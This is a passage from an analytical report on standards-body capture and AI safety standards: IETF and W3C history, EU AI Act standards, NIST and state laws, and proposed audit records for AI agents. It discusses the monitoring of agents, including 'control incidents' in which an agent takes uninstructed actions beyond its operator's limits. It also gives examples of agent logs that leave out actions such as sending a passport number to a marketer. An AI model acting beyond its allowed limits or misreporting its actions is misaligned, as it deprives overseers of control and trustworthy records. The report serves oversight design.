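The leading companies change over time. *The WebStand Project* (2010), which covered 20,697 emails, found that Microsoft and IBM, followed by Oracle, sent the most messages between 2002 and 2006 to the W3C lists it studied. In the same decade, those three companies tried to standardise a way for machines to exchange data over the web. Nottingham, who took part, remembers the effort as a hard-fought contest that "did not end well". A company can evidently dominate the discussion and still fail to get a standard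 that people want.

### Who becomes chair

Chairs decide whether a group has reached consensus, so an employer has good reason to want its staff as chairs. *Competition for Leadership Positions in Standards Development Organizations* (Baron and Kanevskaia, 2021) compared the IETF with 3GPP, the mobile phone standards body. Baron and Kanevskaia collected 310,685 records of meeting attendance by 43,209 people and checked who became a working group chair.

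Experience and expertise mattered most to a candidate's chances at both the IETF and 3GPP. Working for a leading company also helped at the IETF, where people take part as individuals, but not significantly at 3GPP, where they openly represent member companies. Baron and Kanevskaia conclude that asking people to speak for themselves may not keep commercial interests out, and that balanced representation may do more to ensure candidates are chosen on merit. However, two organisations are too few to establish the cause. Big companies may be so common at 3GPP that working for one doesn't set a candidate apart.

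Mergers offer better evidence that the employer matters. A workshop report published by the RFC Editor cites Baron and Kanevskaia's finding that people became more likely to chair a working group after their small organisation merged into a large one. A merger doesn't immediately make anyone a better engineer, but it may give them an employer that pays for the time they spend chairing, which would be a form of influence but not favouritism.

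Some companies are open about wanting to shape standards. In IETF Journal's *Today's IETF Leaders*, Alissa Cooper described a leadership post as "a platform to steer and influence", and said that Cisco liked having people in such posts spend part of their time on interoperability. Cisco's customers buy equipment from several suppliers, so they and Cisco largely share an interest in interoperability.

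### Refusing to build, and leaving

A company can stop a standard without taking part in the discussion. In *The Power of 'No' in Internet Standards*, Nottingham (2026) argues that power lies mainly in deployment, and that companies exercise it most directly by declining to implement something. He recalls an engineer from a very large technology company announcing that its product would not support a specification, which implied that the working group shouldn't bother to adopt it. More often, reviews become a lower priority, or a company agrees to a version too weak to be useful.

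Many proposals are bad, so engineers also refuse for good reasons. A group can tell a sound refusal from a self-interested one only if it hears the reason and can check it.

Companies can also put pressure on a standards body by leaving for another venue. In 2004 the W3C turned down a proposal to extend HTML, so people from Apple, Mozilla and Opera set up a separate group, the WHATWG, to do it. The W3C later worked from the WHATWG's text, and in 2019 it agreed to stop writing a rival version. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla now make up the WHATWG's steering group.

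Four browser makers oversee HTML, the language of web pages. Web users were arguably better off with the WHATWG's version, even if this arrangement sounds like capture, because the W3C had been pursuing a stricter successor that would have broken many existing pages. The risk is that the four companies later agree on something that hurts users and no other body has the means to object.

### What participation counts leave out

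*Analysing Internet Standards Data* (Perkins, Castro and colleagues, 2026) warns that agenda setting, informal coordination and the practical use of power are very hard to infer from public records. Visible activity may also have little connection with what people eventually deploy. Ranking engineers by the number of emails they sent would place one who argued for months and lost above one at another company who simply declined to build the resulting standard.

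Even the data on participants' employers is uncertain. The IETF's database contained 282 variants of the name "Huawei" in May 2026. Zhang and colleagues could establish an affiliation for only 40.8 percent of the people in their study. Xavier and colleagues used a language model to sort W3C members into types, and the model was right in 87 percent of the 60 cases they checked by hand.

A standards body's decisions are better evidence of capture than counts of who attended. When the TLS working group refused to allow static keys, it rejected a request from large banks and their vendors. The W3C's decision on copy protection comes closer to capture, because its members kept the ability to take legal action against researchers, which the technical case for the standard didn't require.

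### Openness and the interests of users

Mark Nottingham has written much of the work on how standards bodies should guard against capture. In APNIC's *Openness in Internet Standards* (2024), he argues that openness is necessary but insufficient. Few people have the knowledge, time and travel budget to take part, and a small group of experts often acts as gatekeeper for each subject. Standards bodies also have no electorate, so they can't claim to represent the public just because anyone could have taken part. In his view, they earn their authority mostly through fair procedures and standards that work.

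Nottingham also takes a kinder view of standards bodies. In two other essays, he describes them as regulators that shape behaviour through the design of technology, and as communities whose members mostly cooperate. Members often change employers but keep their opinions about the right technical answer. Colleagues notice and disapprove when someone tries to steer a result towards one company.

The two views are compatible, but cooperation mainly protects the people who take part. In Nottingham's own example, three router vendors work well together and produce something that suits router vendors. Anyone who arrives later with a different need appears to be disrupting a consensus. This is probably the more serious danger for AI safety, because competing developers may dislike each other's products and still share an interest in a weak requirement.

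The IAB tried to give absent users more weight in RFC 8890, *The Internet is for End Users*. Nottingham, writing for the board, says the IETF should favour users when their interests conflict with those of other parties. Users here include the people whose traffic a router carries, a child's parents and a person who appears in someone else's photograph. The RFC tells the IETF to go to affected groups instead of expecting them to come to it, and describes civil society organisations as "in many ways the best-informed advocates" for users, though they can rarely take part widely.

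RFC 8890 states whom the process is meant to serve, which the definition of capture depends on. But it is Informational and leaves each working group to decide what counts as harm. Users' interests can also conflict, as privacy and parental filtering did over encrypted DNS. Under the RFC, groups should minimise harm in such cases and document any compromise, so outsiders at least have a record to check.

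RFC 9518, *Centralization, Decentralization, and Internet Standards*, deals with power over the finished technology. It represents Nottingham's views, not the IETF's consensus, and defines centralization as a state in which one entity or a small group can exclusively observe, control or profit from an internet function. Email shows how this can happen under an open standard. Anyone may run a mail server, but filtering spam has become so demanding that most organisations pay a large provider to do it. If a large provider rejects mail from a small server, the server's operator has little recourse.

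Nottingham doesn't think a standards body can prevent this through design alone, and he warns that companies may complain about centralization only to hold back a competitor. He recommends making it easy to switch providers. A specification should also be useful as published, because the strongest company can fill the gaps in a bare framework with its own extensions. This advice applies to MCP, which has moved some features into optional extensions. If a safety feature becomes an optional extension, it may work with only one supplier's products.

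### Who writes AI standards

In *What Lessons Can We Learn from the Internet for AI/ML Evolution?*, published in Communications of the ACM, Mallik Tatipamula of Ericsson and Vinton Cerf of Google call for an "IETF for AI", partly because a handful of big companies control the field. An open body would be better than private agreements. But Ericsson and Google were among the ten organisations that employed so many of the IETF's leading authors, so copying the IETF would not by itself spread control more widely.

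In Europe, by contrast, national standards bodies nominate the experts who draft standards to support the EU's AI Act. They also send delegations to the committee responsible, JTC 21, which is run jointly by two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC. Companies don't hold seats on the committee in their own name.

In January 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that tracks lobbying, reported that 55 percent of the 143 JTC 21 members it classified came from companies or consultancies. They included staff of Microsoft, IBM, Google and Amazon.

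The count is good evidence of imbalance but doesn't prove capture. It gives an editor the same weight as someone who only reads the emails, and it puts start-ups in the same category as Microsoft. A consultant may have clients on either side of a question. Individual experts also don't approve CEN and CENELEC standards. The public can comment on drafts, and national bodies vote on them.

A multinational can weaken that defence by taking part through several national bodies at once. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC also decided to let small groups of experts finish the most delayed drafts before sending them back for comment. The membership of those groups now matters more than that of the whole committee.

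Companies have a more direct role in the Agentic AI Foundation, the Linux Foundation body that hosts MCP. Its top-tier members at launch were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The governing board controls the budget and admits new projects, while each project makes its own technical decisions. MCP reserves no technical seats for companies, but when it joined the foundation, its lead maintainers, who had created it at Anthropic, could veto changes. This arrangement separates funding from technical decisions fairly well, but it gives no formal role to the people whose data an agent might expose.

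The Frontier Model Forum is an industry association and does not claim to be balanced. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. Only companies that develop the most advanced models can join, and their representatives govern it. It publishes reports on topics such as testing for dangerous capabilities. Those reports may be technically excellent, since the members know things that nobody else does. A regulator should still treat them as evidence from industry and get a second opinion before turning one into a requirement.

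### Testing the remedies

**Funded seats** would help people who have the knowledge but no employer willing to pay for them to take part. *Repurposing the Wheel* (Narayanan, Seymour and colleagues, 2023), a study of standards in banking, workplace safety and other fields, recommends funds to give more people access to AI standards work. The EU already pays organisations that represent consumers, workers, environmental interests and small businesses in European standardisation. These organisations can comment on the final standards but can't vote on them.

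The IETF evidence suggests that short grants would achieve little. Khare and colleagues found that newcomers were taking longer and longer to become influential, and that those who succeeded usually stayed influential for six or seven years. A fund should therefore support fewer people for longer. Neither the companies nor the committee's chair should choose them.

**Disclosure of funding** takes little effort, and the other remedies depend on it because nobody can limit one company's role without knowing whom it pays. Disclosing only employers is not enough, since a consultant or professor may depend on a client. Baron and Kanevskaia, for instance, disclose that Qualcomm and Intel have helped fund research at the centre behind their study. Readers can take that into account without dismissing the findings.

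AI testing has already had a case of late disclosure. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a mathematics test developed by the research group Epoch AI, and had access to most of the problems. Epoch disclosed the funding only in December 2024, after mathematicians had contributed questions without knowing about it. Earlier disclosure would have let the mathematicians consider the funding when deciding whether to take part.

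**Limits on leadership from one employer** have a precedent in the IETF, where no more than two voting members of the committee that selects leaders may have the same primary affiliation. A similar cap on the chairs and editors of AI safety groups would address the advantage that Baron and Kanevskaia found, but no good evidence yet shows how much it would change the standards themselves. A cap could also exclude the best candidate in a small field. A company could get round it by funding a consultant, so it would work only alongside disclosure of funding.

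**Separating the writers from the testers** has stronger support. In the Hydrolevel case, the people responsible for the boiler code also interpreted it, and a competitor could exploit that. With TLS 1.3, outside cryptographers found an attack that the drafters had missed. Narayanan and colleagues recommend studying bodies that would accredit certifiers, so that certifiers apply AI standards consistently. An independent laboratory still needs protection from pressure by its customers, because a developer that chooses and pays its own tester can switch to a more lenient one.

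AI developers' engineers should still be able to draft text and explain what will fail. The browser trials of TLS 1.3 and MCP's trouble with sessions both showed how much engineers learn from running a system at scale. A group without such people might write requirements that nobody can meet, and the companies it excluded could refuse to adopt the result or write their own standard elsewhere. But people who don't depend on the developers should run the tests and decide whether the group has answered the objections.

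## Where safety standards differ from interoperability standards

Independent testers matter more for a safety standard than for a protocol, and two small games show why. A game here lists what each party gains from every combination of choices.

### Two games

Suppose that firms A and B each use either an old protocol or a new one. If they use the same one, their products connect and each firm earns 3. If they don't, each earns 0. A's earnings come first in each cell:

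| | B uses the old protocol | B uses the new protocol |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses the old protocol** | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **A uses the new protocol** | 0, 0 | 3, 3 |

Once both firms use the new protocol, either one would fall from 3 to 0 by going back alone, so they don't need an inspector to enforce the agreement. But a firm that leaves the old protocol first also falls to 0, so the hard part is getting everyone to move. Browsers and servers avoid this problem by supporting both versions for years, as they did with TLS 1.2 and 1.3.

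Now suppose that the firms choose between testing their AI systems carefully and cutting corners:

| | B is careful | B cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A cuts corners** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If firm B is careful, firm A earns 4 by cutting corners and 3 by being careful. If B cuts corners, A earns 2 by doing the same and 1 by being careful. A therefore gains 1 by cutting corners whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both firms cut corners and earn 2, although each would earn 3 if both were careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The firms could sign a safety standard, but signing it would not change these payoffs.

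A penalty can remove the incentive to cut corners. If a regulator catches a corner-cutter with probability p and fines it F, the expected fine is p × F, which has to exceed the gain of 1 from cutting corners. The fine therefore has to exceed 2 if the regulator catches half of all breaches, and 10 if it catches one in ten.

Firms that compete for many years might police each other instead. Each could stay careful until it caught the other cutting corners, and then cut corners permanently. Let d be the value a firm puts on a dollar of next year's profit, compared with a dollar today. If firms always notice a breach, this threat works when d is at least 1/2. If they notice a given year's breach only with probability q, d has to be at least 1/(1 + q). For q = 0.1 that is about 0.91, so a firm that is even moderately impatient would cheat. The threat is also a poor way to protect the public, because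 carrying it out makes a second company unsafe.

These numbers are invented, and real markets can reward careful firms more. If a firm that cut corners lost enough customers for its payoff to fall from 4 to below 3, two careful firms would have no reason to start cutting corners. Some internet standards also belong in the safety game, because servers with static keys and websites that ignored Do Not Track kept working normally. A shared format for AI agents' signed requests, however, belongs in the protocol game.

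### Hidden breaches and harm to outsiders

The chance of detection in the safety game depends on how often an inspector visits and on whether the inspector recognises a breach. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, published in October 2026 by the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA (the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency), defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the actions.

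Suppose an outsider sees an agent delete a company's database. This could be a control incident, an attack, or an employee's careless instruction. The outsider can't tell which without the operator's records of what people told the agent to do.

Reviewers with full access may still be unable to reach a firm conclusion. At Anthropic, researchers from both METR and the company were very uncertain about what much of the evidence meant. An engineer who tests a TLS connection is rarely that unsure how to interpret the result.

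The games also leave out everyone except the two firms. Suppose each firm that cuts corners does 5 units of harm to people who neither own it nor buy from it. When both firms cut corners, they earn a total of 4 and others lose 10.

Now suppose that cutting corners is more profitable, so that the firms earn 3.5 each when both do it, instead of 2. They would no longer face a dilemma, because both would prefer that neither be careful. They could write a weak standard together and comply with it fully, and outsiders would still lose 10. Monitoring for breaches would not help, because there would be none. Protocols can hurt outsiders too, as the disputes over surveillance showed, but a protocol that fails to connect systems hurts its own users first, and they complain. Someone other than the firms has to decide how much care a safety standard should require.

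### Thirteen doublings

The TLS working group took a little over four years to finish version 1.3, from the first draft in April 2014 to the published standard in August 2018. For comparison, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, for METR) estimates that AI time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on METR's newer tasks, most of which involve software.

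At 3.6 months per doubling, 48 months allows about 13 doublings. That would multiply 27 hours by 8,192, to more than a century of full-time work. This calculation is not a forecast, but it shows that if a committee starts work on a test today, the models on sale when it finishes may bear little resemblance to the ones it had in mind.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested this kind of estimate by allowing for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, which would mean between 12 and 15 doublings in four years. The horizons themselves were less reliable, since a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way. At METR's rate, that shift equals only about four months of growth.

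Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, raises a more serious objection, based on how OpenAI's and Google's staff use AI in their own work. At an 80 percent success rate, horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. A constant 33-fold gap would only delay the problem by about a year and a half. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted, so the true number of doublings may be well below 13. Standards writers would have trouble even if horizons doubled only once a year, because horizons would grow 16-fold in the time it took to write TLS 1.3.

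The TLS group defined the handshake, so the handshake changed only when the group changed it, although attacks on the cryptography kept improving. A group writing AI tests lacks this advantage because it has to measure systems that other people are changing.

Parts of a safety standard go out of date at different speeds. A rule that a named person must approve each release could last for decades, while a set of 1,000 test tasks might be too easy within a year. Drafters should put the two in separate documents, so that a small group can replace the tasks without reopening the rule. Certificates should state the test version and an expiry date. Frequent changes cost money and make results hard to compare across years, but laboratories can make comparison easier by running the old and new tests on the same models for a while.

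### Harmonised standards in the EU

The EU's AI Act depends on standards more directly than any US law does. Most of its duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or an AI component that keeps a medical device safe. The Act states these duties in general terms and leaves the details to standards. For example, it requires a system to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy.

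For AI, a harmonised standard starts with a request from the European Commission to CEN and CENELEC. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews the finished text to see whether it matches the law. If it does, the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the standard then has a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities assume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can show that it doesn't. A company may also prove compliance without following the standard.

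CEN and CENELEC are late with the work. The Commission requested it in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025, then extended the deadline to August 2025, but they missed both dates, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note last updated in October 2026.

CEN and CENELEC then took what they called an exceptional and temporary measure. Under CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a draft that wins enough support at the public comment stage can skip its final vote, and the committee deals with the comments in the next version. An IETF chair following Resnick's advice could not do this, because the group must answer objections before it publishes. The shortcut also matters more in the EU, where a standard with a known fault could still give companies a presumption that they obey the law.

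The first harmonised standard arrived in 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says the standard sets requirements for a quality management system, the procedures a company uses to keep its AI systems in line with the law. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, dates its adoption to 12 July and its legal effect to 14 October. If a company follows EN 18286, its procedures are presumed to comply with the law, but its product is not presumed to be accurate or secure.

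A fact sheet from Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, counts 18 published standards from JTC 21 and 35 in development. Publication alone gives a standard no special legal effect, and by October 2026 only EN 18286 had any. Three important drafts went out for comment in May:

- **Risk management.** This was still a draft in CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026).
- **Cybersecurity.** The catalogue entry for CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* gives a publication date of January 2027.
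- **Logging.** The entry for CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* gives May 2027.

The most capable AI models have the least formal standards. Developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind the main chatbots, have no harmonised standard, and the Commission had not requested one by October 2026. It points them to the voluntary code of practice instead. They can rely on the code to show how they comply, but it gives them no presumption of conformity.

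### What happens when nobody agrees

When an IETF group fails to agree, the delay usually hurts someone, but people can keep using what they have, and it still works. If the TLS group had never finished version 1.3, browsers would still connect with version 1.2. While AIPREF's members argue over definitions, publishers can still use robots.txt.

A law that requires proof of safety could in theory make deadlock in a standards committee much more damaging. If a company may sell a system only after it passes an agreed test, and the committee never agrees on one, the company cannot sell the system. A rival or a campaign group could then keep the system off the market just by prolonging the argument.

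The AI Act doesn't work like that. The European Commission's *Article 43* page, which still shows the provision as it was before this year's amendments, has different rules for different products:

- **A system that ranks job applicants.** The provider checks its own compliance, whether or not a standard exists. Without one it has less certainty about what is enough, but it needs nobody's approval.
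- **A system that identifies people by their faces.** If the provider has applied harmonised standards, or "common specifications" that the Commission can write itself when standards bodies fail to deliver, it can choose between checking its own work and hiring a notified body, which is an officially approved outside assessor. If neither exists, it has to use the notified body. For systems meant for the police or for immigration authorities, a public authority takes the assessor's place.
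- **A regulated product with AI inside.** Some product laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they follow harmonised standards. A manufacturer can use that option only if it also follows standards or common specifications for all the Act's requirements on the AI system itself.

Deadlock therefore leaves only the more expensive route to market in the last two cases. That route could become very slow, because assessors would have to judge systems without an agreed standard and there may be too few assessors. Under Article 43, the Commission must consider their capacity before it requires outside assessment for more kinds of system.

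The EU eventually responded to the missing standards by postponing the high-risk rules. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, cites late standards and delays in setting up national authorities as reasons. The rules will now apply to listed uses, such as hiring and face recognition, from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned, and to AI inside regulated products from 2 August 2028, a year later.

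The regulation also clarifies a grace period. If a company lawfully sells one unit of a system before the deadline, it can keep selling identical units afterwards without meeting the new requirements, until it significantly changes the design. A company with a product nearly ready in November 2027 would have a good reason to release it before the deadline.

Deadlock in the EU, like deadlock at the IETF, has left the old situation in place. In the EU, that meant a market without the new protections, and the people left waiting were job applicants and patients, who have little say in the committee. A company that wants weak rules can gain from a slow committee, but that doesn't prove that any company slowed this one down, and the work was hard enough to explain a long delay.

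Legislators can reduce the temptation by deciding in advance what applies if a standard is late. The rule for face recognition, which requires outside assessment until the standards are ready, already does this fairly well. Companies find outside assessment a nuisance, so they have a reason to help finish the standards. But it doesn't keep them out of the market, so their opponents gain little by stalling. Companies that sell hiring software lack that reason to help, because they can assess themselves whether or not the standards are ready. Temporarily requiring outside assessment would give them one, if there were enough assessors.

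### NIST's guidance and three state laws

In the US, NIST writes guidance that companies may ignore. Its AI centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and its recent documents use "super intelligence" or "SI" for systems that most people still call AI. NIST has been busy in the second half of 2026:

- In July it launched a platform that grades models in selected areas on data held only for that purpose, as Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, reported. This is one way to stop developers from training on the test.
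- The ten practices that it published with the NSA and CISA in October cover an incident from preparation to public disclosure. They include checking that the monitoring works, keeping evidence, and strengthening containment before anyone restarts an agent.
- NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) summarised in November what more than 400 people had discussed in May. NIST plans to update its general guidelines for responding to computer security incidents, and to clarify what developers, deployers and users should each do.
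- A week later NIST (2026) released a draft vocabulary of attacks on AI agents, which it wants other standards to use. Comments close on 18 December.
- NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) asks for comments on a draft about measuring uplift, meaning how much more people can do with an AI system than without it.

NIST can work faster than JTC 21 partly because nobody's right to sell a product depends on what NIST publishes. For the same reason, companies don't have to act on it.

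State laws put some pressure on developers to consider NIST's standards work. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Developers must explain in the framework how they take account of national and international standards, so they can't disregard NIST's work without saying so.

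New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect in 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, beginning in 2028.

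If a developer discovers an incident on 1 March 2027 and both laws cover it, a report is due in New York by 4 March and in California by 16 March. The developer would save effort if both states accepted the same record.

These laws supply some of the detection that the safety game requires, but the fines are small. If a developer can save $5 million by skipping a set of tests, a $1 million fine would not deter it even if detection were certain. With a one-in-ten chance of detection, the expected fine is $100,000. The AI Act lets the Commission fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million, or an expected €30 million at the same one-in-ten chance. Bad publicity and lawsuits may worry a large developer more than New York's fine, but they also depend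 on someone discovering the violation.

Audits should raise the chance of that. But an auditor needs criteria, and a developer largely writes its own framework. If the auditor checks only whether the developer kept its promises, a developer that promised little will do well. A common standard would help most here, because auditors could compare developers' promises as well as their performance.

### What legislators can delegate

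Legislators can benefit from having standards bodies draft technical rules. A standards body can revise a test when it no longer suits newer models, whereas a parliament that has written the test into a statute needs a new statute. Few legislators could write a correct specification for a signed approval message, and developers in different countries would rather build to one text than to several. In *Bridging the Gap Between Standards and Policy* (2025), Mark Nottingham accepts that this division of labour looks logical but explains why it often fails.

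He worries most about laws that require a standard before it exists. Engineers normally take part because they want the standard to work, and a standard that nobody adopts does no harm. Once a law will force companies to follow the standard, they send people to protect their interests, and the group's work becomes more competitive. Consensus is also a poor way to resolve conflicts over social values, especially when countries want different things. Engineers have no authority to settle a controversy that legislators have passed on to them.

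Nottingham reports the common advice that legislators should say only that a standard would be welcome, and refer to one in law after companies have started using it. This is good advice for interoperability standards, where adoption shows that a specification is useful, but poor advice for safety standards. Companies may avoid an effective safeguard because it is expensive, or adopt a useless one because it is cheap, so adoption is weak evidence that a safeguard works. Legislators should look for results from independent trials instead, and may have to pay for them.

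Nottingham's other suggestion suits AI better. He proposes a "configuration layer", a separate body that decides only how to meet a policymaker's goals with existing technology. The European Commission presented a plan for one to the IETF in 2025. That body would choose which existing internet security standards European networks should deploy, so that legislators don't have to cite individual RFCs. Nottingham wants such a body to be open to anyone with relevant knowledge, and to work in public by something close to consensus. The policymaker would host it and might keep the power to overrule objections.

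Face recognition shows how engineers, a legislature and a configuration body could divide decisions. Suppose that police want to scan 100,000 passengers a day at a railway station and stop anyone the system flags. With a strict setting, the system wrongly flags one passenger in 10,000, or about 10 people a day, and misses 20 percent of the people the police are looking for. With a looser setting, it wrongly flags one in 1,000, or about 100 people a day, and misses 5 percent. Engineers can write the test that produces these error rates and make sure that two laboratories get the same results. But engineering expertise doesn't determine how many innocent people the police may stop, or whether they should scan the station at all. A legislature should decide both, and a configuration body could then choose the setting that fits its decision.

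The AI Act divides the work less clearly. It requires providers to reduce risks until the remaining risk is "acceptable" but gives no figure, so the risk management standard has to turn this into something companies can apply. Whoever drafts that standard will influence how much risk the public bears. California leaves even more to the companies, because each developer chooses the thresholds in its own framework.

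The Commission can check JTC 21's work by refusing to cite a finished standard or by citing it with restrictions. But this review comes at the end, when a refusal means further delay, and outsiders find it hard to follow the earlier stages. According to a European Ombudsman document, a complainant questioned the Commission in January 2025 about the transparency rules for CEN and CENELEC and the mix of experts on the committee. The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, has since taken up the issue and published *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) on 27 November.

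Drafters could mark each passage that depends on a judgement about acceptable harm and send it to elected officials with the measured consequences of each option. Publishing more documents would let outsiders see who made a policy choice, but the committee would still be making it. If officials are slow to reply, the committee could publish a cautious interim figure with an expiry date, so that somebody with the authority to decide would eventually have to.

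## Writing a standard for AI agent audit records

If an AI agent buys the wrong ticket or deletes a company's files, somebody will want to know what it did, for whom and under whose authority. In November 2026 the IETF held a birds-of-a-feather (BoF) session called AUDIT on whether to standardise records of this information. A format for such records is similar to an ordinary internet protocol, but the rules that would make the records useful for safety raise most of the problems that came up over TLS, copy protection and DNS.

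### The AUDIT session

In May 2026, Mirja Kühlewind of Ericsson and Henk Birkholz of the German research institute Fraunhofer SIT circulated a draft charter for a working group. The group would produce an architecture, common data formats, extensions to existing protocols such as HTTP and OAuth, and advice on deployment. It would not define auditing policies or compliance frameworks, so it could specify how to record a user's approval, but not which actions need approval or how long a company must keep the record.

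Other IETF participants soon raised problems. In the thread *New draft on AI Agent Auditing and proposed BoF/WG charter*, Thomas Fossati saw "quite a lot of overlap" with existing groups, including OAuth and WIMSE, which works on identities for software that runs across several systems. Kieran Sweeney, an engineer, wanted guidance on chains of permissions in which one step uses a cookie or an API key (in effect, a password for software) instead of OAuth.

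Kühlewind's formal request for a session, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (2026), gave an expected audience of 100. When asked which open-source projects were implementing the work, Kühlewind named only logging frameworks such as OpenTelemetry, and those only as a possibility. The IETF declined the request on 6 July, according to its history of the request (2026).

The topic nevertheless got 90 minutes at the IETF's San Francisco meeting of 14–20 November. The agenda ruled out presentations of draft solutions and set aside 30 minutes for open discussion of the scope and charter. Jonathan Rosenberg was to speak about ordinary users, Warren Kumari about setting up cloud services for companies, and Nick Steele about auditing audio and text. The chairs planned to end with questions to the room. As of early December, it is unclear from the public record whether participants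 wanted a working group.

### Logging and auditing

Kühlewind's agenda slot covered the difference between logging and auditing. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) explains that an ordinary log isn't enough because it may record "payment executed" without linking the payment to what the user asked for or who approved it. Financial rules in the US and the EU already require companies to show that a transaction was authorised.

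In one of their examples, a user asks an agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. Each company's log may be accurate, but the user can't tell which agent made the mistake or whom to ask for a refund.

Kühlewind and Birkholz propose that the user's software, the agent and the outside service each record their own part, using a shared identifier so that an auditor can put the parts together later. They define four types of record:

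- Interaction records contain the user's requests, approvals and refusals.
- Action records contain what the agent did to other systems.
- Delegation records contain the authority that one party gave another.
- Authorization transition records contain changes in permission, such as an approval or an expiry.

Two further mechanisms would make the records harder to dispute. Attestation provides evidence of which software produced a record. A transparency log, which lets operators add entries but not change existing ones, proves that the record existed by a certain time.

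The word "agent" also needs a more exact definition. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) distinguishes a piece of software from one running copy of it. A travel agent program may start a sub-agent to book a hotel. The hotel needs to know that this sub-agent has permission to book, but it may not need the name of the person who gave that permission.

*Security Principal and Verifier Binding for Agent Communication Protocols* (Bu, 2026) separates these claims more strictly. A valid company identifier doesn't prove that a particular copy of the company's agent is acting, and a record that an agent used a tool doesn't prove that the agent was allowed to use it. Bu wants protocol designers to write down, for each claim, who checks it and what happens if the check fails.

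### An illustrative record

Suppose a traveller asks her agent for a refundable economy flight costing at most $300. Her agent passes the request to a booking agency's agent, which spends $385. The agency's log might contain the entry below. It is an illustration, much simpler than Kühlewind and Birkholz's design, and no standards body has proposed it.

| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| Agent | The agency's booking software, version 4.1, running copy 7 |
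| Principal (the person it acts for) | The traveller, under a pseudonym |
| Delegation | One refundable economy flight, up to $300, signed by the traveller's agent |
| Action | Bought a ticket from the airline for $385 |
| Time | 1 March 2027, 10:04 UTC |
| Hash of the previous entry | 151 |

An investigator can compare the action with the delegation and see that the agency's agent spent $85 too much. If the traveller's agent had mistakenly passed on a limit of $400, the delegation would contain that figure, and the traveller would have to take up the mistake with her agent's maker. Without the signature, the agency could raise the limit afterwards.

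The last field protects the entries from later changes. It holds the hash of the previous entry, a short value that a hash function computes from data of any length. A toy version multiplies the previous entry's hash by 31, adds the payment in dollars, divides by 997 and keeps the remainder. The first entry uses 1 as its previous hash. For the flight, 31 × 151 + 385 = 5,066, which leaves a remainder of 81.

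| Entry | Payment | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Train | $120 | 1 | 151 |
| 2. Flight | $385 | 151 | 81 |
| 3. Hotel | $210 | 81 | 727 |

The agency now changes $385 to $285 to hide the overspending. The hash of entry 2 becomes 978, but entry 3 still contains the old hash, 81, so anyone who repeats the calculation finds the alteration.

The agency could also replace 81 with 978 in entry 3. That changes the hash of entry 3 from 727 to 618, and the whole log is consistent again. Only somebody who had kept the old hash, 727, could prove that the agency rewrote the log. Operators therefore have to regularly send their latest hash to a party they don't control, such as a transparency log.

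Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which cover every character of an entry, not just the amount. The standard should let operators replace the function if somebody finds a weakness in it.

Suppose that, between booking the flight and the hotel, the agency's agent also sent the traveller's passport number to a marketing company and wrote no entry for it. The hashes would still be 151, 81 and 727, and they would all match. A chain of hashes protects only what somebody has written down, and it doesn't help if the agent leaves out an action or records a false price in the first place.

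### A test for missing actions

To find missing actions, an auditor needs evidence from outside the agent's log. The airline, the hotel and the traveller's bank keep their own records. The auditor can pick 100 random actions from those records and look for each one in the log. Picking the actions from the log itself would not reveal missing ones, since it contains only recorded actions.

If 2 percent of actions go unrecorded, each check has a 98 percent chance of finding an entry. The chance that all 100 checks find one is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13 percent, so the chance of finding at least one gap is about 87 percent.

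This result depends on several assumptions:

- The outside evidence covers every action, whether or not the agent recorded it.
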